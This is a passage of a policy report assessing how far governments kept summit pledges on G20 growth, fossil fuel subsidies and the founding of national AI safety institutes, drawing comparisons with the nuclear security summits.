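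When governments updated the strategies at the next two summits, only 56 percent and then 63 percent of the key commitments they listed were new. The rest repeated or adjusted earlier ones. In 2017, 67 percent of the measures were new. Adding up the totals from each summit would therefore count many reforms twice.

The last of these reviews, the IMF and OECD's *Quantifying the Implementation and Impact of G-20 Members' Growth Strategies* (2017), found that members were still well short of the target. Even if they completed everything in progress during 2018, which the two organisations thought highly unlikely, the estimated gain would be only 1.4 percent. That estimate included reforms that governments had added since Brisbane to make up the shortfall.

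Actual growth disappointed even more. In late 2015, BOOM's *G20 leaders falling US$4 trillion short of growth target* reported that forecasters had lowered their expectations for global growth six times since the pledge. They expected G20 output in 2018 to be about $2 trillion below the earlier forecast, instead of the promised $2 trillion above it. Halfway through the five years, the Australian Financial Review's *Why the G20's growth pledges have foundered* concluded that the commitment "looks like a dud".

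How well the G20 kept its growth pledge depends heavily on which of these figures one uses. Governments had implemented 61 percent of the key commitments by 2017. They had secured about 57 percent of the promised gain, if the model is right and the later measures count. On von Furstenberg and Daniels's scale, which compares the change achieved with the change promised, output $2 trillion below the forecast would score −1, the worst possible result.

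Weak growth does not prove that the reforms failed, because output might have been even lower without them. The World Economic Forum's *4 strategies for achieving the G20's growth aims* (2014) pointed out soon after the summit that members could meet most of the target and still grow more slowly than forecasters had expected when members set it. This makes the promise very hard to test, because although the target sounded like a result, the only way to check it was with a model of what the leaders' policies ought to achieve.

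### The promise to phase out fossil fuel subsidies

In 2009, G20 leaders promised to "phase out over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies". They asked ministers to identify their own country's subsidies and plan how to remove them, but set no deadline. They also did not define "inefficient", so a government that considered its subsidies efficient could claim to have kept the promise without changing any of them.

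Later attempts to fill the gaps had little success. G20 members discussed a deadline at a meeting in Beijing but could not agree on one, even though China and the United States both pressed for it, according to BusinessGreen's *G20 nations fail to agree timeline for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies*. The European Union set a deadline of 2020, and the G7 set one of 2025. The G7's deadline does not seem to have helped much. *How the G7 Can Advance Action on Fossil Fuel Subsidies in 2025* (2025), by the Canadian-based think tank IISD, reports that G7 members' subsidies rose by more than $40 billion in 2023, two years before the deadline.

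The G20 has followed up the promise mainly through voluntary peer review. Two countries each write a report on their own subsidies, then review each other's and make recommendations. Pairs have included China and the United States, Germany and Mexico, and Indonesia and Italy. Progress was slow from the start. IISD's *All Change and No Change*, written ten years after the pledge, calculated that members would need until 2025 to finish the reviews at the pace they were going. Each country is also reviewed only once, so the reviews do not show whether it later followed the advice. A London School of Economics commentary found that nobody consistently tracks any of the joint promises to end these subsidies, and that no G20 country regularly reports how much it spends on them.

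The comparison therefore has to rely on outside estimates. *Raising ambition on fossil fuel subsidy reform in G20 countries* (Urazova, Laan and colleagues) puts the G20's fossil fuel subsidies at more than $850 billion in 2022, when energy prices were at record levels. IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025) gives $794 billion for 2023, the latest year with data. Emerging economies nearly halved their subsidies between those two years, while advanced economies increased theirs by almost 15 percent. The two totals come from different publications and may not be strictly comparable.

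Even a reliable subsidy total would be a poor measure of what governments had done. Urazova and colleagues found that, apart from a few major reforms in large emerging economies, subsidies had risen and fallen with world fuel prices rather than with policy. Suppose a government caps the price of petrol at $1.00 a litre while the market price is $1.20, so it pays 20 cents on every litre. If the market price climbs to $1.60, the subsidy triples to 60 cents, though the policy hasn't changed. If the government then raises the cap to $1.10, it has made a real and probably unpopular reform, but it still pays 50 cents a litre, two and a half times as much as at the start. When market prices fall again, governments that have done nothing will appear to have made progress.

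The Research Group's scores have also varied widely. *Improving G20 Compliance to Control Climate Change* (Kirton, Warren and Koch 2017) reports that compliance with energy pledges fell from 82 percent for the Seoul summit in 2010 to 10 percent for 2016, mainly because members had not phased out their subsidies. The low score agrees with the outside evidence, but the high one is harder to explain because Urazova and colleagues found little systematic progress at any time after 2009. The energy pledges the analysts selected in 2010 may have been easier to keep, or members may have earned credit early on for writing plans they never carried out.

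Some governments did act. Canada, for example, introduced rules for phasing out inefficient subsidies. IISD thinks the G7 and G20 promises were partly responsible for steps like this, and that is probably a fair judgment. Research on five G20 countries found that they could end 30 to 55 percent of their subsidy measures immediately with little disruption, so lack of technical knowledge was not the main obstacle.

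Recent work has mostly moved to smaller groups that resemble the nuclear summits' gift baskets. Seventeen countries, only three of them individual members of the G20, have joined a coalition whose members promise to publish a list of their subsidies and a plan to end them. Seven had published or updated their lists by late 2025, and Belgium and the Netherlands had submitted plans. Producing these documents does not itself cut spending, but outsiders can check which countries have done it.

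The G20 leaders' declaration from Johannesburg in November 2025 did not repeat the subsidy promise. The G7 had dropped it from its own summit texts a few months earlier. Like the trade standstill, the promise disappeared from the leaders' texts before most members had kept it.

### What governments think of their own follow-up

G20 members rate the group's follow-through lower than the Toronto analysts do. South Africa's G20 Presidency surveyed the members in May and June 2025 for the G20@20 Review, published that December, and 20 of the 21 replied. Only about four, or one in five, rated the group as effective at implementing and monitoring its commitments. Kirton puts the same members' average compliance at 71 percent.

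The two figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Compliance scores cover action on selected pledges, while officials answering a survey may be thinking of results, lapsed promises, or what other countries failed to do. Officials can also judge the G20 more harshly than its record deserves, especially in a year of open conflict between members. But these officials had attended the negotiations and had no obvious reason to make the G20 look worse than it was.

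Members blamed poor follow-up on geopolitical tensions, changes in political priorities and competing demands at home. They said pledges did best when leaders were strongly committed and the pledge closely matched national priorities. In citing the second condition, the governments themselves came close to describing the selection effect.

Members gave their highest ratings mostly to new bodies and schemes with a specific task. Eighty-five percent of them counted the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation, among the group's most effective initiatives in its field. Three quarters said the same of the G20's debt relief schemes of 2020. Members gave lower ratings to the economic plans that followed the response to the 2008 crisis. The Review lists the Brisbane growth target among its milestones in economic policy, but does not state there whether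 members met it. Members' views on trade and energy were mixed.

The Review recommends fewer priorities, shorter declarations and more regular stocktakes, in which working groups would check progress with help from international organisations. The three pledges suggest that such checks also need governments to supply information and agree on what will be measured. The WTO could no longer track many subsidies when governments stopped answering its questions, and the peer reviewers of fossil fuel subsidies had no agreed definition to work with. The IMF and OECD did better with the Brisbane pledge because they had a list of measures, a rule for excluding old plans and a date for judging the results. Members' implementation rate rose at every review, but the two organisations could not make them finish on time.

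## What became of the AI safety institute pledges

There appears to be no official list of the AI safety institutes that governments promised around the AI summits, and no agreed date for judging them. The table below was compiled for this report and is current as of early December 2026. "Unconfirmed" means there is no clear current evidence either way, not that a government broke its promise.

| Institute | Pledge and nearest AI summit | Does it exist, and who heads it? | Own staff and budget? | Published tests or research? | Promised mandate today? |
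|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | October 2023, days before Bletchley | Yes; Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Yes; over 100 technical staff | Yes | Mostly; no focus on bias |
| United States | November 2023, as Bletchley opened | Yes; Arvind Raman, acting | Yes, but only $10 million a year | Yes, but reports on AI systems stopped in 2026 | Partly |
| Japan | December 2023, seven weeks after Bletchley | Yes; head unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes; testing guides in 2024 | Unconfirmed |
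| European Union (AI Office) | January 2024, between Bletchley and Seoul | Yes, as a unit of the office; head unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Guidance for developers in 2025 | Yes; set by the EU's AI Act |
| Canada | April 2024, a month before Seoul | Yes; head unconfirmed | Funded in 2024; now unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Singapore | May 2024, at Seoul | Yes, in an existing centre; head unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes; joint tests in 2024 | Unconfirmed |
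| South Korea | May 2024, as host at Seoul | Yes; head unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| France | January 2025, days before Paris | Yes; head unconfirmed | No; existing agencies share the work | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| India | January 2025, days before Paris | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Australia | November 2025, three months before New Delhi | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
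| Germany | June 2026, four months after New Delhi | Not yet; formally decided | Not yet | Not yet | Scope still unsettled |

Only six of the eleven are clearly summit-timed pledges: those of Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, France and India. Canada's came a month before a summit and would be a seventh if that counts as "shortly before". Japan announced its institute after the Bletchley summit. The EU's AI Office came out of the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and probably would have existed without any summit.

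The institutes also differ in how much their governments had to do to keep their pledges. Singapore named an existing university research centre as its institute, and France asked several existing agencies to work together under a new name, so both could keep the promise almost as soon as they made it. Britain and the United States had to recruit specialists, whom AI companies pay far more than governments do.

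The early history of the AI safety institutes is fairly well documented. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) puts the British, American and Japanese institutes in the first wave. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also lists Singapore's institute and the safety unit in the EU's AI Office among the bodies that governments set up in the months after the Bletchley summit. There is much less evidence of what most of these bodies do now.

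Published counts of AI safety institutes can be too high. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's. But the government announcement they link to is about the Seoul Statement of May 2024, which Britain signed along with nine other countries and the EU. At least four of those countries (Australia, France, Germany and Italy) had no institute then. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany did not formally decide to create one until 8 June 2026. In August they still described its scope as unsettled and discussed what legal form it should take, how it should pay its staff and where it should be.

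Membership of the international network of institutes, which grew out of the Seoul Statement, is also weak evidence on its own that a country has an institute. Australia joined in November 2024, a year before it announced one. The table leaves out Kenya because membership is the only sign of an institute there. India announced an institute and hosted the 2026 summit but is not a member.

### Britain: a new name and a narrower remit

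The British institute easily passes the first three tests. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the main developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes a public summary of two years of model testing on subjects such as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use the British body's free testing software, Inspect.

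The institute has also outlasted the Conservative government that founded it, which lost power in July 2024, and has continued through a change in its own leadership. Jade Leung, who had helped to set it up, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later, the institute's directors signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

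The UK institute's mandate is disputed. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the interior ministry.

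The renamed UK body's remit is narrower than the one promised at Bletchley. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original goal of exploring all the risks of AI. The 2023 announcement explicitly included social harms such as bias and misinformation. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

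Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name changed little, but the institute had never done much about bias, and the government had neglected that part of the founding pledge even before the name change.

There is still a strong case that the pledge was kept. The 2023 announcement also covered the most extreme risks, including loss of human control over AI, and the government did not drop those. Kyle (2025) explained the new name to the chair of the parliamentary science and technology committee by pointing to serious risks with security implications. In a ministerial statement the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves", and described the institute as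 critical to dealing with these risks.

A more serious objection is that the institute promised to test new models before their release but has no legal power to demand access, so companies can refuse it. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but the interruption showed that Britain cannot keep this part of its pledge alone. New legislation could oblige companies to cooperate, though British law might not settle a dispute with Washington.

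Britain has mostly kept its pledge. It founded a well-staffed institute that tests advanced models and publishes results, but later removed bias from the institute's remit. Someone who thinks bias is among the main dangers of AI could reasonably rate Britain lower.

### The United States: an institute in name, then not in name

The American pledge is harder to judge because the institute has changed more. When the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, evaluate models and prepare technical guidance for regulators, including on algorithmic discrimination. The institute opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

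In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and added protecting American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. The center was renamed again in autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the administration prefers.

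Its problems go well beyond the name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre:

- receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (which would therefore be around $80 million)
- has had no permanent director since the summer
- has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform
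- was recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to two former officials

The administration hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting head while still directing NIST, CAISI's parent agency (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The missing reports matter most for the pledge because outsiders cannot judge the tests without them. Members of Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others told the news agency that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

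The centre has not stopped publishing altogether. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. The draft gives guidance on testing rather than test results, but guidelines were part of the original promise, and this one appeared two weeks after the Associated Press story.

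Other signs suggest that the centre has support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, belongs to the president's party. If Congress passed the bill, a later administration would find it harder to abolish the centre. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

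Whether the United States kept its pledge depends on how the pledge is read. If it was a promise to set up an institute, it was fulfilled by early 2024. If it was a promise of a government body that evaluates dangerous capabilities and writes guidance, it is partly kept, with much less public evidence than a year ago. If it was a promise of a *safety* institute with the broad remit announced in 2023, the second Trump administration abandoned it in June 2025. The second reading seems fairest because it is based on what the body does, not on its name or opening date.

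A new name is generally a poor test of whether an institute's purpose has changed. Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name but kept most of the safety work. The first American renaming came with a change of purpose, while the second mainly reflects the president's preferred term for AI. Germany put both "safety" and "security" in the name of its planned institute before deciding what the institute will do.

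### The rate under different tests

Each row below adds a condition to those above it. The lower percentage counts only institutes confirmed to meet all the row's conditions, while the higher one assumes that every unconfirmed institute meets them too.

| Test | Certainly pass | Certainly fail, or not yet ready | Unconfirmed | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body exists | 8 | 1 (Germany) | 2 | 73–91% |
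| It also has a named head, its own staff and budget, and published work | 2 (Britain, United States) | 2 (France, Germany) | 7 | 18–82% |
| It also has a permanent head and still publishes test results | 1 (Britain) | 3 (France, Germany, United States) | 7 | 9–73% |
| It also keeps the whole of its promised mandate | 0 | 4 (Britain, France, Germany, United States) | 7 | 0–64% |

On the loosest test, governments have kept at least eight of eleven pledges, and one of the other three is only six months old. On the strictest test, applied to the same eleven bodies on the same day, no institute certainly passes and at least four fail.

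The ranges are wide because evidence is missing. Japan, for example, published guides to testing in 2024 and may well meet every criterion, but confirming this would require checking its current budget and mandate. The lower figures do not estimate how many governments broke their promises. The higher figures, which drop from 91 to 64 percent, are more useful here because they fall only when there is evidence against an institute.

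The pass rate on the first test changes little if only the six pledges clearly timed to a summit are counted. Five of them certainly pass (83 percent), and only India's institute is doubtful. With so few cases, recoding one institute would change the rate by 17 percentage points, so the comparison cannot show whether announcing an institute at a summit makes a government more likely to found it.

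Two coding decisions are debatable. France fails the second test because it created no separate organisation, but its agencies together may do as much testing as a small institute. Britain fails the strictest test because its mandate lost one subject, the same result as for the United States, which made larger changes. If a mostly kept mandate were enough, Britain would pass, and the range would be 9 to 73 percent.

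The only two institutes that certainly have staff, money and published work are the two oldest, and their mandates have demonstrably changed. The younger institutes may look more faithful to their pledges partly because their governments have had less time to change their minds, and partly because fewer journalists write about them.

### The Seoul Statement and the network

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU made a joint pledge on AI safety science. The pledge, set out in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), affirms the importance of international coordination in the field. The UK government said at the time that the signatories had committed to work together to launch an international network of publicly backed institutes, build a common understanding of AI safety, and align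 their work on research, standards and testing.

The first part was easy to check, and the governments kept it within six months. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members:

- Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which all signed the Seoul Statement
- Kenya, which did not sign it

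Nine of the eleven signatories (82 percent) have joined. Germany and Italy have not, though Germany's new institute could bring the total to ten.

The network has lasted. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, according to the British AI Security Institute (2026).

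It is harder to say how far the members have aligned their work. Three of the institutes tested AI systems together in 2024, and larger joint exercises followed in 2025. Since then the network has mostly worked on methods. In San Diego, members held technical workshops with researchers and companies and sought agreement on how to evaluate advanced AI. NIST (2026) calls the outcome a "preliminary consensus" on automated tests, with a list of open questions.

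Without shared testing methods, governments and companies can't tell whether a worse result from one institute means a more dangerous model or a harder test. But agreeing on methods doesn't commit anyone to run a particular test, publish the result or act on it. The members, whose network no longer has "safety" in its name, have done better at the scientific cooperation they promised than at reaching a common understanding of safety.

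The network's members also want different things from it. NIST says that the American centre will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement, and that much of the San Diego consensus reflects the centre's own work. A government has a reason to stay in a group whose joint texts reflect its methods, which may help to explain why the United States hosted this one a few weeks after boycotting the G20 summit in November 2025.

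The collective pledge therefore has a better record than the looser wording would suggest. Its most definite part, launching a network, was also the easiest to fulfil, since members only had to send officials to meetings. Aligning research, standards and testing has no deadline, and no one has defined what would complete it, so an analyst could code it as "in progress" indefinitely.

### Who else is keeping count

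No published tracker appears to score the institute pledges, and the Toronto group has not scored a G7 pledge about the institutes. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, has come closest to promising a tracker. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it said it would track commitments from all four AI summits and say "exactly where we stand on implementation". It later announced two tools for measuring progress in responsible AI, around the time of a United Nations meeting on AI governance. Neither announcement contains results for governments.

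The summits provide little follow-up. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a 2026 review, finds that the series still depends on informal arrangements, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host. A new host has little reason to spend its own summit checking promises others made at the last one. Hosts are already lined up until 2028, so a rule requiring each to report on the previous summit's pledges would at least have someone to carry it out.

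Trackers do exist for company pledges. At Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies for assessing severe risks from their most advanced models and handling any that became too great. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, shows published policies from twelve companies. These include ten of the original sixteen (63 percent), and the other two are Magic and Nvidia.

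The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, applied a stricter test and got a worse result. A week after the Paris summit, it compared the companies' policies with the details of the promise and found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the watchdog's tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

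The two results are compatible. METR's list records whether a company has published a policy, while the Midas Project checked whether the policy contains everything promised and failed any company that missed one item. Some companies have also published or revised policies since February 2025. Neither tracker can be used to score governments, but both start from a fixed list of signatories and name the ones that have fallen short, which the official announcements about institutes do not do.

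Governments could create a similar tracker for the institutes by publishing each one's head, staff numbers, yearly budget, completed tests and current remit, and noting what had changed since the founding announcement. Public bodies routinely publish most of these facts, and Britain's department already reports several of them to Parliament. Changes to the remit would need the most careful tracking, because a government that narrows it can still truthfully report that its institute exists, employs experts and publishes research.

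## Which nuclear and G20 findings apply to AI safety institutes

Within two years, governments had completed almost all of the easier pledges they made at the nuclear summits, such as those on training centres and conferences, but only about half of those on treaties, materials and reactors. A pledge to open an AI safety institute is usually one of the easier kind. Keeping the institute funded and useful for ten years is much harder, and few of the nuclear pledges required anything similar. The table lists the main findings from the nuclear and G20 summits, the condition each depends on, and whether AI safety institutes meet it.

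| Earlier finding | Condition | Do AI institutes meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments kept 80 percent or more of their house gifts from 2010 | The task is a single act | For opening, yes; for running, no |
| Removals and ratifications lasted | The act is hard to undo | No |
| Regular summits put pressure on governments | Leaders expect a report at the next one | Summits are frequent, but governments need not report |
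| Countries completed costly removals | A donor pays | Rarely |
| Compliance can fall when a new government takes office | The pledge depends on current policy | Yes |
| Outsiders could check individual pledges | The result is visible | Existence is visible, but test results often are not |
| Certain features of G20 pledges go with higher scores | There are hundreds of pledges to compare | No |

### Opening an institute and keeping it open

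The institutes have followed the pattern of the easier nuclear pledges so far, since at least eight of the eleven exist.

The nuclear record is a poor guide to what happens after an institute opens, because an institute needs money every year and a completed uranium removal does not. Suppose ten governments remove their uranium and ten others each open an institute that has a 10 percent chance every year of losing its budget or mandate. After five years, all ten removals would still be in effect, but on average only about six institutes would still have their budget and mandate (10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9). The 10 percent is illustrative, but even a small yearly risk adds up, and a fulfilment rate calculated soon after the institutes open would not include these later losses.

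For AI safety institutes, the nuclear summits' record on offices and funds is a better comparison than their record on uranium. Holgate credits the summits with raising the status of the IAEA's nuclear security office and steadily increasing its funding. Yet the office's spending fell by more than a third within three years of the last summit. An AI institute's budget could likewise rise and fall with leaders' attention.

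### The next summit as a deadline

The AI summits have been more frequent than the nuclear ones, with four in 27 months compared with four in six years. Governments have used the pressure of an upcoming summit mainly on companies. The Oxford Martin School points out that governments at Seoul got AI developers to promise to present their risk policies at the next summit, in Paris.

Governments set themselves no such deadline for the institutes. No text from Seoul, Paris or New Delhi appears to require a government to report on what its institute has done, and there is no sign yet that the next summit, in Geneva, will ask for this. Before the Seoul meeting, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, recommended that it show progress since Bletchley and begin a long-term plan. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* later warned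 that early successes, including the first institutes, would not alone sustain the summit series.

Nuclear security had one series of leaders' summits, while AI is discussed at many separate meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a few weeks in 2026 in which the UN gathered all 193 member states in Geneva to discuss AI governance, the International Telecommunication Union held two more meetings, and China prepared for a world AI conference in Shanghai. A government can make its announcement at whichever meeting suits it best, and the next host may have no reason to ask about it.

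Even with reporting, summits may do less to support AI safety institutes than they did to secure uranium. Gill, the historian of the nuclear summits, writes that repeated meetings forced participants to bring new proposals every two years. That suits one-off projects, but an institute in its fourth year gives a leader little new to announce.

### Who pays in poorer countries

The United States and other donors paid for many of the nuclear removals. Ukraine alone expected more than $60 million in American aid for giving up its highly enriched uranium, most of it a one-off cost. AI safety institutes need continuing funding. Ignoring inflation, the same sum would run an institute with the American centre's budget for six years, or one with the British institute's budget for about nine months.

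No donor appears to have offered this for a national institute in a poorer country. The nearest example is a research centre, the African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town. Britain announced support for it under a programme it runs with Canada, according to The London Weekly's *UK launches new AI initiatives to support Africa's development at G20 summit*. The UK government says the hub will help African researchers and policymakers detect and deal with harm from AI, and that its launch matches the priorities of South Africa's G20 presidency. The pledge was timed to a summit, but it came from the donor, and a university laboratory has no government mandate to test companies' models.

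Britain has also offered to lend expertise. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Andy Burnham was opening up the AI Security Institute's capabilities to other countries. This resembles the technical help that American officials offered before the nuclear summits, and it costs much less than building an institute from nothing. However, a country that depended on British testers would share their problems, such as losing access to new American models, as they did for 17 days in September.

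Gill is now a leading advocate of funding this kind of capacity. He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 2016 to 2018 (World Economic Forum, *Amandeep Singh Gill*) and was appointed the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy in June 2022 (Carnegie Council, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*). At the New Delhi summit he called for massive investment in institutions that can govern AI and mentioned a proposed global AI fund (New Kerala, *UN Envoy*). If Chayes and Chayes are right that governments often break promises for lack of money and expertise, such a fund would help more than another round of pledges. It would also have to pay running costs for many years, which donors to the IAEA's nuclear security work have been reluctant to do.

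### Changes of government

All four nuclear summits took place under the American president who had proposed them, but the AI institutes have not had that stability. When the United States changed president in 2025, the Toronto scores fell quickly, and the American institute soon had a new name and remit.

In Britain, a new government has so far raised the institute's standing. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that in July the new prime minister broke up the department that had housed the institute and moved the institute to an AI taskforce that answers directly to him. The latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much the institute will receive. Being close to the prime minister brings the institute money and attention but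 also makes it more dependent on one leader's interest.

A host's G20 priorities can change within a year. When Britain confirmed in November 2025 that it would host the 2027 summit, the government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* emphasised growth, fair trade and investment. Burnham has now promised to put AI at the top of the agenda, but a successor could just as easily move it down.

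Putting an institute into law is the nearest equivalent to ratifying a treaty. The EU's AI Office has a legal mandate, and the American centre would gain one if Congress passed the bill now before it. A legal mandate is harder to undo than a ministerial announcement, but it does not guarantee funding, and legislators can change it. Brookings notes that the EU has already postponed parts of its AI Act.

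### What outsiders can check

Anyone can confirm that an AI safety institute exists, but it is much harder to tell whether its tests would detect a dangerous model. Outsiders cannot examine an unpublished test the way one can weigh a shipment of uranium.

Some researchers think AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the most capable models need huge, visible data centres and advanced chips. Each item on one international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Governments could therefore concentrate on the five to ten largest AI developers. This assumes progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power. Even if it does, a government that knows who is training a large model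 still does not know what the model can do, so the institutes' findings remain important and hard to check from outside.

Governments keep secrets partly out of habit. Cann and colleagues say that governments broke a taboo with their nuclear progress reports, which described their work over several pages without revealing sensitive details. AI institutes could likewise withhold instructions that would help an attacker and still publish which models they had tested, for which risks, and whether the developer had fixed the problems they found.

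### What a handful of cases can show

The six institute pledges clearly timed to a summit have almost the same fulfilment rate as the nuclear pledges in Cann's 2012 count, but the two rates are not equally informative:

| | Kept | Rate | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledges from 2010 | 56 of 68 | 82% | 72–90% |
| Summit-timed institute pledges | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |

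These intervals treat each pledge as an independent case from a larger group of similar ones. The institutes are not fully independent, because a policy change in Washington can affect most of them at once, so the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

Kirton and Rapson used 277 G20 pledges to test whether deadlines, strong wording or ministers' meetings matter. The six institute pledges are far too few for such a test. Three of the six came from Britain, South Korea and France, which each announced an institute around a summit they were hosting. G20 hosts also score slightly better on compliance. Hosting an AI summit may encourage a government to announce an institute, but it does not ensure that the institute is substantial. France, for example, asked existing agencies to share the work.

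### Proposals to reuse the older models

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds comparisons between AI and nuclear history in four areas: the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Voluntary summit pledges are only one of the possible models from nuclear history.

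Others prefer binding treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents, because both combine legal duties with technical inspections. Voluntary pledges include neither, but treaties need willing parties. Cann and colleagues explain that the Obama administration turned to voluntary pledges partly because Washington was sceptical of new treaties. Washington remains sceptical of new treaties on AI.

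Schemes resembling the house-gift approach have appeared in other fields, which shows that voluntary pledges are convenient for governments but does not prove that they work. Naomi Egel of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in 2016 that a global programme against infectious disease had adopted similar "action packages", and that countries' individual climate pledges had helped to break a deadlock at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Davenport, who co-wrote the nuclear pledge counts, has since suggested using summits for disarmament too (*Nuclear Disarmament Summits*, 2024). Officials may have arrived at these schemes for similar reasons without copying the nuclear summits.

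Unlike the nuclear summits, the climate version belongs to a permanent series of conferences and includes detailed monitoring and reporting, which governments agreed on as part of the package, according to Cann and colleagues. Egel doubted whether voluntary pledges would lead to greater effort over time or would mostly pick "low-hanging fruit". That doubt applies strongly to AI institutes, since opening one is often the easiest step.

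The Oxford Martin School has proposed a firmer structure for the AI summits. Its authors, who wrote before the Paris summit, include Henry de Zoete, now one of the heads of the British institute. They compared the series with the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences and recommended four main changes:

- Keep annual summits, but add meetings between them to track earlier commitments.
- Retain a small core team from one summit to the next, with the rest of the staff supplied by the host.
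- Have the previous, current and next hosts plan the agenda together.
- Choose each host two years ahead, through bids from within a rotating region.

The interim meetings would help the institutes most, because they would give officials a reason to report progress before leaders arrived. The authors acknowledge that too many fixed rules could discourage hosts, who are more likely to put political effort into a summit they can shape. The authors also think that sustained political will is more important than any particular structure, which fits the nuclear experience after 2016.

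They also want a core group of leading AI countries to negotiate on advanced systems, with wider participation in a second track on AI's benefits. Their possible core group has sixteen members, including China and the United States but no country from Africa or Latin America. The organisers of the nuclear summits also limited participation. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that American officials first wanted about 20 countries and ended up with 47. The group was too large for intimate talks, yet it still offended countries that were left out, some of which later resisted building on the summits' conclusions at the IAEA.

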